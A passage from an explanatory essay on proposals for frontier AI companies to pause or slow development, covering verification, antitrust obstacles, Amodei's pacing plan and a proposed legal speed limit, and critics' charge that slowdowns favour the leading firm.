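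Verification is the main technical obstacle to an agreement to pause. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that anyone who kept going in secret could take the lead. An agreement would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

American competition law is another obstacle to an agreed pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the reason for them. In 1978, the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a defense of engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help prove an illegal agreement. A company that pauses on its own doesn't run this risk. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law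 that requires everyone to stop at a specified level of danger, because companies that obey it would not be conspiring.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing development without halting it. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Hassabis endorsed the general idea within nine hours. Amodei argued that American companies should not slow by more than their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them.

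### Would a slowdown suit the leader?

Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic's June appeal came just as the company was preparing to go public. In September the investor and former Trump official David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic, which was winning the race.

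Karpf's most convincing argument is about the evaluators. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, they will eventually apply to join the company, and if the industry pays them well, they won't be independent. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. Amodei does ask governments to require other companies to have evaluators, so the two men disagree more about who should design the legal duty than about whether one is needed.

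If a slowdown stops every firm where it is, the leader keeps its lead, but a limit on the most advanced models shrinks that lead. In the cooperative outcome that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leading firm pauses while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. Anyone who suspects Anthropic's motives could ask whether it would accept such a limit.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Every company would lose the same number of days, so the leader would stay ahead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No rival had to do the same. The voluntary wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, as we would expect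 from the payoff table when a company can't count on others to follow.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay was too short to matter, or hoped that a law would soon slow the company's competitors too.
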